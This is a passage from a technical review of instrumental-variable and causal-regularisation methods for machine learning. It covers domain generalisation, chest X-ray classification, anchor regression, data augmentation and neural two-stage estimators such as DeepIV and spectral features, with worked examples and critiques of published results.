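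4. Train c to predict the label of a domain-1 image from the features of a same-class image in domain q.

The names of both stages are slightly misleading. Line 3 matches whole distributions of features instead of predicting one image's features from another's. In line 4, paired images always have the same label, so predicting the domain-1 image's label is the same as predicting its partner's. Line 4 therefore trains the classifier by ordinary supervised learning, on features that line 3 has made to resemble those of domain 1.

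If line 3 succeeded completely and the classes were equally common in each domain, line 4 would be equivalent to training on domain 1 alone, including its backgrounds. Yuan and colleagues use a dataset in which one domain has bright dogs and dark cats and the other has dark dogs and bright cats. If the domain with bright dogs were domain 1, perfect matching would give dark dogs the features of bright dogs. This would restore the association between brightness and species that the second domain could have broken.

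IV-DG seems better described as a method for aligning features class by class, as other domain generalisation methods do. Even imperfect alignment can help, perhaps because it makes the network less sensitive to style, but the proof about instruments does not explain this benefit.

### What IV-DG achieved

In the linear simulations, Yuan and colleagues gave all the domains the same values of F, so the pairs were genuine. They generated eight training domains and a test domain, each with 20,000 points. With enough data, the instrument method using two domains estimated the true slope more accurately, and predicted the test labels better, than averaging the least-squares slopes from several domains. This confirms the algebra for matched pairs. In a non-linear simulation with 600 input features, IV-DG again used two training domains and classified the test data more accurately than three competing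 methods that used all eight.

The tests on real images used two datasets, PACS and Office-Home. PACS has seven object categories in photographs, art, cartoons and sketches, and Office-Home has 65 categories in four styles. All models started from a pretrained ResNet-18 network. The table gives percent accuracy, averaged over the four choices of test domain.

| Method | PACS | Office-Home |
|---|---|---|
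| Ordinary training, as published earlier | 79.94 | 60.51 |
| IV-DG without the two instrument stages | 81.63 | 61.90 |
| Best competing method | 83.1 | 63.12 |
| IV-DG | 84.42 | 64.23 |

The first two rows are both ordinary training on pooled domains, so the difference between their results must come from implementation. The fairer comparison is between the second and last rows, where the instrument stages add 2.8 points on PACS and 2.3 on Office-Home. Within PACS, the largest gain was on sketches, from 74.44% to 78.68%, while the gain on photographs was only about one point.

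Yuan and colleagues used validation images from the test domain to choose domain 1 and the weights on the other domains, as some earlier work had done. Someone training a model for an unseen domain would have no such images, but the results in their tables suggest that this made only a modest difference. With equal weights and the worst choice of domain 1 each time, IV-DG would still have averaged about 83.3% on PACS and 63.6% on Office-Home, slightly above the best competing methods.

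Pretraining may also have helped. Yu (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, argues that supervised pretraining on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, leaks information about the test domain because its images and categories may resemble those in the test. This also affects the competing methods, so it undermines the absolute scores more than the ranking. The scores are also well below current ones, such as the 98.5% on PACS and 93.2% on Office-Home that Lyou, Choi and colleagues (2026) reach by using language embeddings, numerical representations of text, to guide training.

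Yuan and colleagues also ran a more relevant test, using data with a known bias. Besides the dogs and cats, they used a set of 460,723 faces. In one domain the women were under 30 and the men were 40 or older, and in the other domain the ages were reversed. The task was domain adaptation, so the model could use unlabelled images from the test domain during training. IV-DG beat six adaptation methods on both datasets, and the improvement was especially large on the faces.

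These results are hard to interpret because pairing images by class requires labels in both domains, and Yuan and colleagues do not explain how they paired images whose labels were supposed to be unavailable. If they used the true labels, the task would have been much easier, because pooling two labelled domains with opposite biases largely cancels the biases without an instrument.

### Colour and texture as instruments

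*Automatic Visual Instrumental Variable Learning for Confounding-Resistant Domain Generalization* (Cao, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) objects that instruments chosen in advance may violate the conditions for a valid instrument and cause severe bias. Its method, VIV-DG, instead learns an instrument from the image. X is a representation of the object's shape and contour, Z is a learned representation of attributes such as colour and texture, Y is the class, and U is any confounder, recorded or hidden.

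Cao and colleagues train the model in alternating phases. They extract an initial representation of the shape, learn the visual instrument under constraints that express the instrument conditions, use the instrument to train a predictor that should resist confounding, and then refine the shape representation. They use the constraints to try to limit the bias from invalid instruments. The constraints can make Z informative about X, but they can act only on quantities that the model represents, so independence from a hidden confounder remains an assumption.

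Colour seems a doubtful instrument for shape. Painting a sketched cow brown would not change its outline, so any correlation between colour and shape must come from something that affects both. An instrument can be correlated with the input through a common cause, but here the obvious common cause is the species, which is the label. *Humanoid-inspired Causal Representation Learning for Domain Generalization* (2025) makes nearly the opposite assumption. In its graph, hidden confounders influence colour and texture, and shape is the more reliable feature because it varies less between domains.

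In the coloured digits of Arjovsky and colleagues, colour is clearly an invalid instrument for shape. With each variable coded as −1 or 1, shape agrees with the label 75% of the time, which gives a covariance of 0.5. In one training set, colour agrees with the label 90% of the time, which gives 0.8. Colour was chosen from the label alone, so its covariance with shape is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Using colour as the instrument therefore gives a slope of 0.8/0.4 = 2, when the true effect is 0.5. With one feature, this error would not change which label the model picks.

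Economists have a similar problem with instruments computed from variables already in the data. *Constructing an Instrument as a Function of Covariates* (2025) tests such instruments and finds that the estimates are not robust when the true structural function is non-linear, probably because a computed instrument adds no outside variation. If a variable has a non-linear effect on the outcome and the analyst models it as linear, the instrument correlates with the part of the effect that the model misses, which violates exclusion.

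Cao and colleagues report better generalisation than earlier methods on PACS, Office-Home and Digits-DG, a set of digits in several styles. That would be useful whatever the explanation, but it does not show that colour is a valid instrument, because a network that learned to rely less on colour and texture would also do better on sketches.

### A learned instrument for chest X-rays

In medicine, a model may recognise a hospital's equipment instead of a disease. *Instrumental Variable Learning for Chest X-ray Classification* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a rare disease whose images often contain the same letter marker or medical device because doctors treat the patients similarly.

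Here Z is a representation learned from the X-ray and patient information such as age and sex. U is a second learned representation, meant to capture the confounders. A small network combines the two into what Nie and colleagues call the causal representation, which serves as X. Y is a list of diseases.

Three training losses are meant to make the instrument Z valid. They reduce the mutual information between Z and U, increase it between Z and X, and reduce it between Z and Y. Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The third loss does not express exclusion, which requires only that Z provide no further information about Y once X and U are known. If an input has a real effect on the label, a valid instrument for that input must be correlated with the label. In the first 2SLS example, the covariance of Z and Y was 1, and if it had been zero,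 the estimated slope would also have been zero.

One of the other losses trains the instrument to predict the disease, which directly opposes reducing its mutual information with the label. Another trains the confounder representation to carry no information about the disease, though a confounder is by definition associated with the label. The final classifier receives both the causal and confounder representations. No fitted input replaces the original, so this is not two-stage regression in the sense used so far.

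Exclusion is also implausible for the patient information. Age affects the risk of heart disease whether or not anyone takes an X-ray, so an instrument that contains age has a path to the label that doesn't go through the image.

Nie and colleagues' method had a higher average AUC than the best competing methods on three public datasets: 0.867 versus 0.850 on NIH ChestX-ray14, 0.923 versus 0.917 on CheXpert, and 0.812 versus 0.807 on MIMIC-CXR. But each comparison used training and test images from the same dataset, where a model that exploits a confounder has an advantage, so the higher AUCs are not evidence that the method removed the confounder.

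In ablations on MIMIC-CXR, the three validity losses, which are meant to make the instrument valid, helped the weaker versions of the model, raising the AUC from 0.751 to 0.773 in one case. The full model's AUC was 0.812 with or without them, so they do not explain why it did better than the weaker versions.

*Dual Causal Inference* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from an overlapping group, uses a learned instrument in answering questions about medical images. The input combines the image and the question, and Y is the answer. Its design is closer to two-stage regression, because a network rebuilds the input from the instrument and passes the result to the part that produces the answer. Xu and colleagues report improvements on four benchmarks, including one designed to test performance under a changed distribution.

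But they too train the instrument to have as little association as possible with the answer. The rebuilt input comes from the instrument alone, so if this training succeeded completely, the rebuilt input would contain no information about the answer. The model can therefore predict the answer only to the extent that the penalty fails to remove the association.

### The hospital as instrument

In *CIV-DG*, Bai, Su and Nie (2026) use a recorded variable, the hospital, as the instrument Z. The hospital affects the image X through its scanners and procedures. Y is the recorded diagnosis, and U contains hidden influences such as unmeasured severity and systematic annotation errors. Patients do not choose hospitals at random, so Bai and colleagues also use demographic information D. They assume that Z is independent of U among patients with the same D, which makes the hospital a conditional instrument.

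In their graph, a patient's true condition and the hospital's equipment produce the image. The diagnosis depends on the true condition, D and U. The image does not appear in the equation for the diagnosis, so ordinary 2SLS would estimate its effect as zero, as in the earlier example where Z was a property of the camera.

CIV-DG avoids this outcome by penalising the predictor instead of replacing its input. Let p be the predicted probability of disease and e = Y − p the error. Within each demographic group, the average error should be the same at every hospital:

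E[e|Z, D] = E[e|D].

A second network, the critic, learns to find differences between hospitals that correlate with the error, and the predictor learns to reduce those correlations while still predicting the diagnosis. This resembles the compromise between least squares and 2SLS that Rothenhäusler and colleagues propose.

The penalty can help when part of the image identifies the equipment. Suppose an image has two features, A = Y + Z + V and B = Z + W, where Y is the label, Z is the scanner's effect, and V and W are noise. All four are independent with variance 1. Feature B could be a mark the scanner leaves in the corner. Least squares predicts Y as 0.4A − 0.2B, with a mean squared error of 0.60, but its error still depends on Z. Requiring the error to be uncorrelated with Z gives (A − B)/3, which removes the scanner's effect entirely and has a mean squared error of 0.67. If Z has variance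 9 at new hospitals, the least-squares error rises to 0.92, while the error of (A − B)/3 stays at 0.67. Without B, the predictor would have to ignore the image to satisfy the condition exactly.

This example assumes that the hospital is unrelated to the disease. But Bai and colleagues point out that specialist hospitals receive more complex cases, and they list severity among the reasons patients go to a particular hospital. In their X-ray experiments, D contains only age and sex. Two women of 70 may go to different hospitals because one is much sicker, so Z is not independent of U given D. These differences between hospitals' patients are part of the motivation for the method, but they violate its main assumption.

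Referral by severity can even make the penalty encourage the shortcut. Suppose a demographic group is split equally between a specialist hospital, where 30% have the disease, and a local one, where 10% do. A predictor that uses only signs of disease might give ill patients an average probability of 60% and healthy patients 10%. These averages are consistent with correct probabilities for the group as a whole. The average prediction is then 0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 10 = 25% at the specialist hospital and 0.1 × 60 + 0.9 × 10 = 15% at the local one.

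The predictor therefore underestimates the rate by five percentage points at the specialist hospital and overestimates it by five at the local hospital, although it ignores the scanner. The method penalises this difference, which the model can easily remove by recognising the scanner, then adding five points at the specialist hospital and subtracting five at the local one. The model would then depend on the equipment, which the method was supposed to prevent. Recording severity in D would help, but severity is often part of what the model has to infer from the image.

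Chaibub Neto's subtraction handles this difference in disease rates better because it estimates the hospital's effect on the image while holding the diagnosis fixed. But differences in severity among patients with the same diagnosis could distort that estimate, and the method still cannot adjust images from new hospitals.

The X-ray experiments also have few hospitals to learn from. They treat three public datasets as the values of Z and leave one out for testing, so training compares only two sources within each of eight age and sex groups. If the datasets use different rules for labelling disease, Z also affects the label directly. *Exploiting Independent Instruments* (Saengkyongam, Henckel and colleagues, 2022) proves that an analyst can identify more by requiring the error to be fully independent of the instrument, not merely uncorrelated with it. CIV-DG restricts only the average error.

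Its results are nonetheless good. Bai and colleagues chose their settings without using the test domain, which is an improvement on IV-DG. On the X-rays, the average AUC was 84.15%, compared with 80.12% for ordinary training and 83.51% for the best competing method. They also tested tissue slides from five medical centres, selecting the data so that the centre was associated with an artificial demographic variable. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 55.20% with ordinary training to 70.46%. The best competing method reached 69.85%, and the difference between the two methods is smaller than the reported variation between runs.

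The most informative comparison replaced the instrument with random values, much as Bound and colleagues did with quarters of birth. Worst-group accuracy was still 66.85%, and the AUC on the X-rays was 82.50%. Bai and colleagues emphasise that using the real hospitals gave better results, which is some evidence that the instrument contributes. But random values contain no information about scanners, so about three quarters of the improvement in worst-group accuracy and about 59% of the improvement in AUC must have come from something else.

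## Can data augmentation take the place of an instrument?

The random values that Bai and colleagues tried in place of hospitals had no effect on the images. In data augmentation, a program does change the images, by rotating, cropping or recolouring each one at random during training while keeping its label. Engineers normally do this to vary the training examples and reduce overfitting. *An Analysis of Causal Effect Estimation using Outcome Invariant Data Augmentation* (Akbar, Kilbertus and colleagues, 2025) proposes using augmentation against a hidden confounder when the analyst has no instrument.

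### A random change as an experiment

Someone who wanted to know whether pasture makes annotators write "cow" could show them animals on randomly chosen backgrounds. Data augmentation is an attempt to imitate this experiment by altering the inputs after annotators have labelled them. It relies on what Akbar and colleagues call outcome invariance, the assumption that the structural function f gives the same value for the altered input as for the original. For example, an annotator who writes "cat" under an upright picture would also write "cat" under a tilted one.

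Suppose someone had tilted the picture before the annotator saw it. The label would have been the same, because f is assumed not to change with the tilt, and neither the confounder nor the noise in the label depends on it. Tilting the picture afterwards and keeping the old label therefore produces the same data as tilting it beforehand. Akbar and colleagues describe this as a soft intervention, because it changes how the input arises without setting it outright. The confounder still affects the input, but some of the input's variation is now random and unrelated to the label.

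### Why 2SLS fails on augmented data

Let T be the random setting of the alteration, such as the angle of the tilt. T meets the three conditions for an instrument. It shifts the altered input (relevance), it affects the label only through the input (exclusion), and it is unrelated to any confounder because it comes from a random number generator (independence).

Akbar and colleagues also require the instrument to carry information about the label, a fourth condition that usually goes unstated. T fails this condition because its alterations change the input but not the label. Fuel cost was useful because it moved both fares and sales, so the analyst could divide the change in sales by the change in fares. With T, the same division always gives zero.

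To see the consequence, take the earlier example with Z renamed S and with a second input that records the background:

X₁ = S + U, X₂ = U and Y = X₁ + 2U + e.

X₁ is the shape of the animal and X₂ is the colour of the ground. The label depends on shape with a slope of 1 and does not depend on ground colour, so the true slopes are (1, 0). Least squares gives (1, 2) because ground colour is correlated with U. If we add random noise T, with variance 1, to the ground colour, T predicts X₂ in the first stage but not X₁. The second stage then gives a slope of zero on X₂, which the analyst had already assumed in choosing the augmentation, and leaves the slope on X₁ undetermined. This is the worst case of the rank problem, because T moves the input only in directions that have no effect on the label.

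### Anchor regression

The compromise between least squares and 2SLS that Rothenhäusler and colleagues propose is called anchor regression. It splits the prediction error into the part that a variable Z, the anchor, can explain and the part that it cannot, and it chooses the slope b that minimises

E[(unexplained part)²] + g E[(explained part)²].

In the original example with one input, X = Z + U and Y = X + 2U + e, the error is

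Y − bX = (1 − b)Z + (3 − b)U + e.

The explained part is (1 − b)Z, so anchor regression minimises (3 − b)² + 1 + g(1 − b)². Setting the derivative to zero gives

b = (3 + g)/(1 + g).

At g = 0 the slope is 3, the same as regressing Y on X after removing from both everything that Z explains. The slope falls to 2 at g = 1, which is least squares, and to 1.33 at g = 5. As g grows, it approaches 1, the 2SLS slope.

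Anchor regression can also be computed as least squares on altered data. 2SLS replaces the input with its fitted value, while anchor regression replaces it with the residual plus √g times the fitted value, then does the same to the label. *Deconfounding and Causal Regularization for Stability and External Validity* (2020) points out that the test data don't need to include the anchor.

Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that in a linear model, the anchor regression objective with weight g equals the largest average squared error over all shifts in the anchor's contribution up to a size set by g. In the example, if the variance of Z changes from 1 to s, the error of slope b is (3 − b)² + 1 + s(1 − b)². This rises with s, so its maximum over all s up to g is the anchor regression objective.

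| Weight g | Slope | Error, variance of Z = 1 (training) | Variance 5 | Variance 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 5 | 21 | 81 |
| 1 (least squares) | 2 | 3 | 7 | 22 |
| 5 | 1.33 | 3.9 | 4.3 | 6 |
| Limit (2SLS) | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The causal slope has the same error however far Z shifts, but it makes no use of U. The slope of 1.33 makes some use of U, but its error depends slightly on Z. It has a lower error than both least squares and the causal slope when the variance of Z is between 2 and 11. Unlimited shifts are rare in practice, so an intermediate weight will often predict best, though it is difficult to know the limit in advance.

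An anchor may also be an invalid instrument. Rothenhäusler and colleagues allow it to affect the label or the hidden confounder directly, and *Distributional Anchor Regression* (2021) makes only one structural requirement, that nothing else in the graph affects the anchor. The guarantee about shifts still holds, but the slope need no longer approach the causal one as the anchor's weight grows. Suppose that the anchor moves U instead of X. The residual for slope b contains (3 − b)U, so a large weight pushes the slope towards 3. A slope of 3 misstates the causal effect, but its mean squared error is 5 however much U varies, whereas the causal slope's is 4Var(U) + 1, which grows without limit as Var(U) increases.

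### IV-like regression

Akbar and colleagues call a variable that meets the first three conditions, but perhaps not the fourth, "IV-like". Their IV-like regression minimises

(2SLS risk) + α × (ordinary risk),

where the first term is the squared error in predicting Y from the expected prediction given T, and the second is the usual squared error. The first term restricts the search to slopes that are consistent with the instrument conditions, and the second chooses among them. In the linear case this is anchor regression with g = 1 + 1/α, so a small α corresponds to a large weight.

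Their theorems concern linear models with normally distributed variables and unlimited data. They measure how far an estimate h is from the truth by its causal excess risk, the extra squared error it would have if someone set the inputs independently of the confounder:

CER(h) = (h − f)ᵀ Σ (h − f),

where h and f are the estimated and true slopes and Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs. The main results are that

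CER(augmentation with IV-like regression) ≤ CER(augmentation) ≤ CER(least squares).

Data augmentation helps only if the alterations vary spurious features, meaning features that confounding has given a weight they should not have. Otherwise, it does no harm.

In the example with shape and ground, least squares gives slopes of (1, 2) on the two features and an excess risk of 4. Augmentation with noise of variance 1 gives about (1.67, 0.67) and an excess risk of 2.22, and IV-like regression with g = 5 gives (1.91, 0.18) and 2.02. These results agree with the theorems, but the excess risk never falls below 2, however strong the augmentation, because the confounder U also affects shape, to which no noise is added. As the ground becomes less informative about U, the regression relies more on shape as a proxy for it, so the slope on shape moves from its correct value of 1 towards 2 even as the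 overall risk falls.

Another theorem shows that IV-like regression on augmented data is equivalent to training against the worst alteration within a limit, again 1 + 1/α times the normal strength. In the linear case with added noise, we could skip the first stage and get the same slopes by making the noise √g times larger. IV-like regression seems more useful for alterations with a natural maximum, such as rotation, which cannot exceed a full turn, but the theorems do not cover these alterations.

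### Simulations, a photodiode and coloured digits

Akbar and colleagues ran simulations on 2,048 examples with 32 inputs. Least squares got worse as confounding increased. Augmentation came closer to the true slopes, and IV-like regression came closer still. 2SLS was unstable, as one would expect without the fourth condition. The best α was intermediate, although a smaller one would have been better with unlimited data.

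These simulations favored augmentation because the noise varied all 31 directions that have no effect on the label. Anyone who knows all 31 also knows the direction of the true slopes and only has to estimate their length. In another version, the augmentation included each of those directions with probability 2/3, and the ranking of the methods did not change.

The first real dataset came from an optical device. A laptop screen showed nine-pixel images to a webcam, and a photodiode measured the light as a voltage, which was the label. A hidden variable controlled two extra lamps, one shining on the webcam and one on the photodiode, so it confounded the image and the label. Because the experimenters had recorded the lamps' setting, Akbar and colleagues could estimate the true slopes and compare each method with them. The table shows normalised excess risk, averaged over 12 datasets, where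 0 means a method recovered the true slopes and values near 1 mean almost pure confounding.

| Method | Rotations and flips | Shuffled pixels | Added noise | All of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.827 | 0.827 | 0.827 | 0.823 |
| Augmentation | 0.617 | 0.513 | 0.707 | 0.513 |
| Augmentation, IV-like regression | 0.623 | 0.527 | 0.639 | 0.509 |
| Augmentation, 2SLS | 0.689 | 0.973 | 0.955 | 0.640 |

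Augmentation clearly improved on least squares. The evidence that adding IV-like regression helps further is much weaker. It helped noticeably only with added noise, where the gain was smaller than the standard error of either score, and it did slightly worse with rotations and shuffled pixels. (The row shows the version that sets α by estimating the length of the true slopes.) The method of *Causal Regularization* (2022), which compares a disturbed dataset with an undisturbed one, did nearly as well as plain augmentation when given augmented and original images, scoring between 0.543 and 0.727.

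The scale also makes the results look better than they are. An estimate that the image has no effect would score exactly 0.5 by definition, and no entry in the table is below that. Some of the improvement may come from augmentation shrinking slopes that were far too large. But two methods designed to shrink slopes scored about 0.82 in the same comparison, so shrinkage does not automatically help. Shuffling the pixels also produced a larger improvement than adding noise, and it is a more plausible invariance because it leaves the total light unchanged.

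On the coloured digits of Arjovsky and colleagues, augmentation again did much better than ordinary training, and one version of IV-like regression had the best result overall. The augmentation made small random changes to hue, brightness, contrast, saturation and position. Changing hue changes colour, so the augmentation was at least partly aimed at the spurious feature, although Akbar and colleagues say that it does not directly manipulate colour.

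They apply their theory here by drawing the causal graph as a loop. The image determines the correct label, random flips turn it into the recorded label, the recorded label determines the colour, and the colour enters the image. If someone set the image from outside, the average recorded label would be 0.25 + 0.5f(x), where f(x) is the correct label, so rounding it to 0 or 1 would recover f. The loop neatly treats the image as both a cause and an effect of the label, but it describes how a program could generate the digits better than it describes how people take photographs of objects such as cows.

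### Several labels, or no recorded anchor

Other researchers have extended anchor regression beyond a single label. Durand, Varando and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-distribution robustness for multivariate analysis via causal regularisation*, show that the guarantee holds for any loss that is linear in the joint covariance matrix of inputs and labels. If L is such a loss, the worst case over anchor shifts up to strength g is

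L(Σ) + (g − 1) L(Σ_A),

where Σ is the full covariance matrix and Σ_A is the part the anchor explains. Multiple linear regression qualifies, as do reduced-rank regression, which forces many labels to depend on a few combinations of inputs, and partial least squares, which looks for combinations of inputs and labels with high covariance. Canonical correlation analysis does not, because it maximises correlation, and correlation involves dividing by variances that themselves change with the anchor. In simulations, adding the penalty still made it somewhat more robust.

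Durand and colleagues tested the idea on climate models, predicting how much of the temperature change at each place on a map came from outside influences such as greenhouse gases. The anchor was the climate's natural variation from decade to decade. They trained on four climate models in which this variation is small and tested on three in which it is larger. With g = 5, the share of variance explained rose from 0.506 to 0.537 on the test models and fell from 0.510 to 0.500 on the training models. With g = 100, it was slightly lower on both, at 0.533 and 0.487. The improvement on the test models is modest, but it came with the kind of shift that the theory describes.

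The second test is less convincing. It used models to predict ten measures of air quality from the weather, with the season as the anchor, and tested each model on a season left out of its training data. The average squared error was 0.821 for ordinary regression, 0.780 for anchor regression and 0.770 for ridge regression, which penalises large slopes and uses no anchor. Anchored partial least squares did better, at 0.723, and beat ordinary regression in 22 of 24 cases. Without a comparison to unanchored partial least squares, we cannot tell how much the anchor contributed.

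Two papers from late 2026 do without a recorded anchor. *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* (Berarducci, Lembo and colleagues, 2026) compares two environments, such as two experimental conditions, using only the difference between their covariance matrices. Suppose that Z has variance 1 in one environment and 5 in the other. The variance of X is then 2 and 6, and its covariance with Y is 4 and 8. Dividing the change in covariance by the change in variance gives 4/4 = 1, the causal slope, although nobody recorded Z. If U had changed by the same amount instead, the answer would have been 12/4 = 3. Berarducci and colleagues accept this. Their general goal is robust prediction, and they treat recovering the causal slope as requiring further assumptions. Their guarantee does not require a linear causal model, but it covers only new environments that differ in the same directions as the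 first two.

Yang, Scheidegger and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments*, need only one dataset. They create artificial environments by giving more weight to examples with certain predictions, and penalise a predictor whose average squared error varies between them. This resembles augmentation because the analyst creates the variation instead of finding it. But to recover the causal function, they assume that everything else affecting the label is independent of the causal prediction, which rules out the kind of confounding in our example. In that example, if the variables are normally distributed, the least-squares slope of 2 is the only one whose squared error does not depend on its prediction, so the penalty would keep this confounded slope and reject the causal one.

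### When the assumed invariance is wrong

Augmentation reduces dependence only on the features it varies. Randomly tilting an image does not remove the pasture, and randomly changing its colours leaves the texture of the grass in place. Akbar and colleagues suggest that an analyst who does not know which features are spurious could apply every available alteration that preserves the label, in the hope that some of them vary the spurious features. Under their assumptions, this does not reduce causal accuracy, but it relies on every assumed invariance being correct.

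Suppose colour is a real sign of the species, so that Y = X₁ + X₂ + e, where shape (X₁) and colour (X₂) are independent with variance 1 and there is no confounder. Least squares gives the correct slopes and an error of 1. Adding noise of variance 1 to the colour halves its slope and raises the error to 1.25. IV-like regression with g = 5 reduces the colour slope to 1/6 and raises the error to 1.69, because it enforces the mistaken assumption more strictly. The mistake cannot be detected from the augmented data, because the program copies the old label however it changes the image.

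An invariance also holds only for a particular label. Rotating a 6 by 180 degrees turns it into a 9, which would make the label wrong for a program that reads postcodes. The same rotation is harmless in the task of Arjovsky and colleagues, where both digits are labelled as high. Similarly, changing a bird's colour is safe when the label is "bird" but not when it is the species.

If Y is the animal itself and not an annotation, outcome invariance does not help in choosing edits. No edit to a photograph changes the animal, so erasing the cow is as outcome-invariant as erasing the pasture. The theorems would still hold, but the predictor with no causal excess risk would ignore the image. Anyone augmenting photographs therefore has to judge whether an edit preserves the evidence about the animal, as Enouen and Galhotra in effect did when they pasted bamboo behind a waterbird. That is a reasonable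 way to choose, but it relies on knowing what cows and waterbirds look like, not on T's resemblance to an instrument.

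## What changes when the inputs are high-dimensional and the stages are neural networks?

Most of the derivations so far relied on the structural function f being linear. A neural network usually learns a nonlinear function, so the second stage has to work differently.

### Fitted inputs and a curved second stage

Suppose that

X = Z + ZV and Y = X² + ε,

where V is hidden, independent of Z, and has mean 0 and variance 1. V also affects ε, so it is a confounder, but Z is a valid instrument. The true structural function is x². The fitted input is E[X|Z] = Z, but the average of X² is

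E[X²|Z] = Z² E[(1 + V)²] = 2Z².

The average label for a given Z is therefore 2Z², so a second stage that receives Z as its input learns the function 2x² instead of the correct x². For an input of 3, it predicts 18 instead of 9. Neither more data nor a larger network would fix this error.

To see where the factor of 2 comes from, let V be 1 or −1 with equal probability. When Z = 1, X is 0 or 2, so its square is 0 or 4 and averages 2. The fitted input is 1, and so is its square.

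Econometricians call this mistake the forbidden regression. Its harm depends on how the spread of X changes with the instrument. If X were Z + V, the average of X² would be Z² + 1, and the second stage would learn the right curve with an intercept 1 too high.

When the inputs are images, the first stage can also blur them. If the instrument determines an object's size but not its vertical position, the fitted image averages over all the positions and shows the object as a vertical smear. A network trained on these fitted images gets no training on sharp ones.

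The second stage should instead look for the f that satisfies

E[Y|Z] = E[f(X)|Z],

which means applying f to the inputs before averaging. The two best-known neural methods do this in different ways.

### DeepIV

DeepIV, which Jason Hartford and colleagues introduced in 2017, follows the equation directly:

1. Train a network to estimate the whole distribution of X for each value of Z. The version that Xu and colleagues tested in 2020 describes this distribution as a mixture of ten bell curves.
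2. For each training example, draw many inputs from the distribution that goes with its Z, apply a second network f to each draw, and average the results.
3. Adjust f to bring these averages closer to the labels.

At Z = 1 in the example, the draws are 0 and 2, so f(x) = x² has an average of 2, which matches the average label. We have to average f over the draws before comparing it with the label. If we compared them one draw at a time, the squared error would also penalise f for varying between draws. The best-fitting multiple of x² would then have a coefficient of E[2Z² × 2Z²]/E[8Z⁴] = 0.5, half the true value.

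Estimating a distribution is manageable when the input is a single number. In simulated data on airline tickets, where the input was the price, Xu and colleagues found that DeepIV performed well even after they replaced each customer's type with a picture of a handwritten digit. When the input is an image, DeepIV has to estimate a joint distribution over thousands of pixels, and in their image experiment it produced no meaningful predictions. They also call this difficulty "forbidden regression", although this is an estimation problem, not the error described above.

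### Deep feature IV

Xu and colleagues' method, deep feature IV, models the structural function as f(x) = wᵀψ(x), where ψ is a network that computes features of the input and w is a list of weights. Because f is linear in the features, E[f(X)|Z] = wᵀE[ψ(X)|Z], so the first stage only has to predict the average of each feature given Z, rather than estimate a distribution. In the example, the feature is x². Regressing X² on Z² gives 2Z², and regressing Y on 2Z² gives the correct slope of 1.

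Nobody knows the right features in advance, so the algorithm learns them by alternating between the stages:

1. Hold ψ fixed. Train a second network φ, together with a matrix M, so that Mφ(Z) predicts ψ(X).
2. Hold φ fixed. Find the weights w that best predict Y from Mφ(Z), then adjust ψ to reduce the remaining error, recalculating M as ψ changes.
3. Repeat until the estimates settle, then return f(x) = wᵀψ(x).

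The two stages can use different examples, since line 1 needs no labels and line 2 needs no inputs. The regression is done in a network's last layer, as in Chaibub Neto's adjustment, but here the network continues to adapt to the regression.

Xu and colleagues tried training φ and ψ together to predict the label, and it failed. The error in predicting the label fell, but the first-stage error became large and unstable, and the estimate of f did not improve. The model had learned to predict the label directly from the instrument, without using the input.

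Their image experiment used dSprites, a set of computer-drawn shapes. Each input was a noisy picture of a heart, 64 by 64 pixels. The instruments were the heart's size, rotation and horizontal position. Its vertical position was the hidden confounder, which changed the picture and also raised or lowered the label by up to 16. The structural function was

f(X) = (‖AX‖² − 5000)/1000,

where A is a fixed matrix of ten rows of random numbers between 0 and 1. Deep feature IV had a lower error than two other instrumental-variable methods, one based on kernels and one on a contest between two networks. Xu and colleagues show the errors only in a plot.

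This is a rather favourable test. Each row of A computes a sum of the pixels with positive weights, so f depends mostly on how many pixels the heart covers, and therefore on its size, which is one of the instruments. The program also drew the vertical position independently of the instruments, which makes them valid by construction.

Even here, we cannot tell from the instruments whether vertical position affects the label. Its average is the same for every value of Z, so adding any multiple of (vertical position − average) to f leaves E[f(X)|Z], and therefore the second-stage fit, unchanged. Penalties on large weights may keep this term out of the network, but the data do not rule it out. This is the rank condition again, in a form that applies to curved functions.

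### Spectral features

Deep feature IV searches for features that help predict the label. Another approach is to learn the features that the instrument moves most. For any instrument and input, under mild conditions, there is a list of paired functions pᵢ(X) and qᵢ(Z), each scaled to have an average square of 1, such that

E[pᵢ(X)|Z] = σᵢ qᵢ(Z).

σᵢ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how strongly the instrument affects the feature pᵢ. The list starts with a constant function, for which σ is 1, and continues in decreasing order of σᵢ. The functions pᵢ are called spectral features because they come from a singular value decomposition, the standard way to break a matrix or operator into independent parts.

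If f = Σ cᵢpᵢ, then E[Y|Z] = Σ cᵢσᵢqᵢ(Z), so we can recover each coefficient cᵢ by averaging Y × qᵢ(Z) and dividing by σᵢ. An error of 0.01 in that average becomes an error of 0.02 in the coefficient if σᵢ is 0.5, but an error of 1 if σᵢ is 0.01. A small σᵢ is the non-linear version of a weak instrument. In the experiment with hearts, vertical position has a σ of zero, so a method that uses only features with a positive σ leaves it out.

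Sun, Moulin and colleagues (2024), in *Spectral Representation for Causal Estimation with Hidden Confounders*, proposed learning such features with neural networks. Their training objective is to minimise

E′[(ψ(X)ᵀφ(Z))²] − 2E[ψ(X)ᵀφ(Z)],

where E averages over the real pairs of input and instrument and E′ over pairs matched at random. The objective favours features that agree for real pairs and not for random ones. It does not use the labels, so the analyst can also train on unlabelled inputs if their instrument values are known.

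Meunier, Moulin and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Spectral Feature Learning for Instrumental Variable Regression*, prove that the minimum of this objective gives exactly the first d spectral features, where d is the number of features the networks compute. They also prove that, with these features and n labelled examples, the error in f is of the order of

(the part of f that the first d features cannot express) + √(d/n)/σ_d.

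They describe three cases. In the good case, f depends on features that the instrument moves strongly, and both terms are small. In the bad case, the features can express f, but σ_d is small; if σ_d is 0.05 instead of 0.5, the analyst needs 100 times as many examples to keep the second term the same. In the ugly case, f depends on features outside the first d, and more labelled data does not help unless the analyst also learns more features. Their simulations broadly follow this pattern, and the method fails completely when f depends on none of the features that the instrument moves.

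The ugly case seems a serious concern for photographs. A camera's settings might change brightness a lot but barely change the visible shape of an animal. The first spectral features would then describe brightness, even if brightness had little effect on the label.

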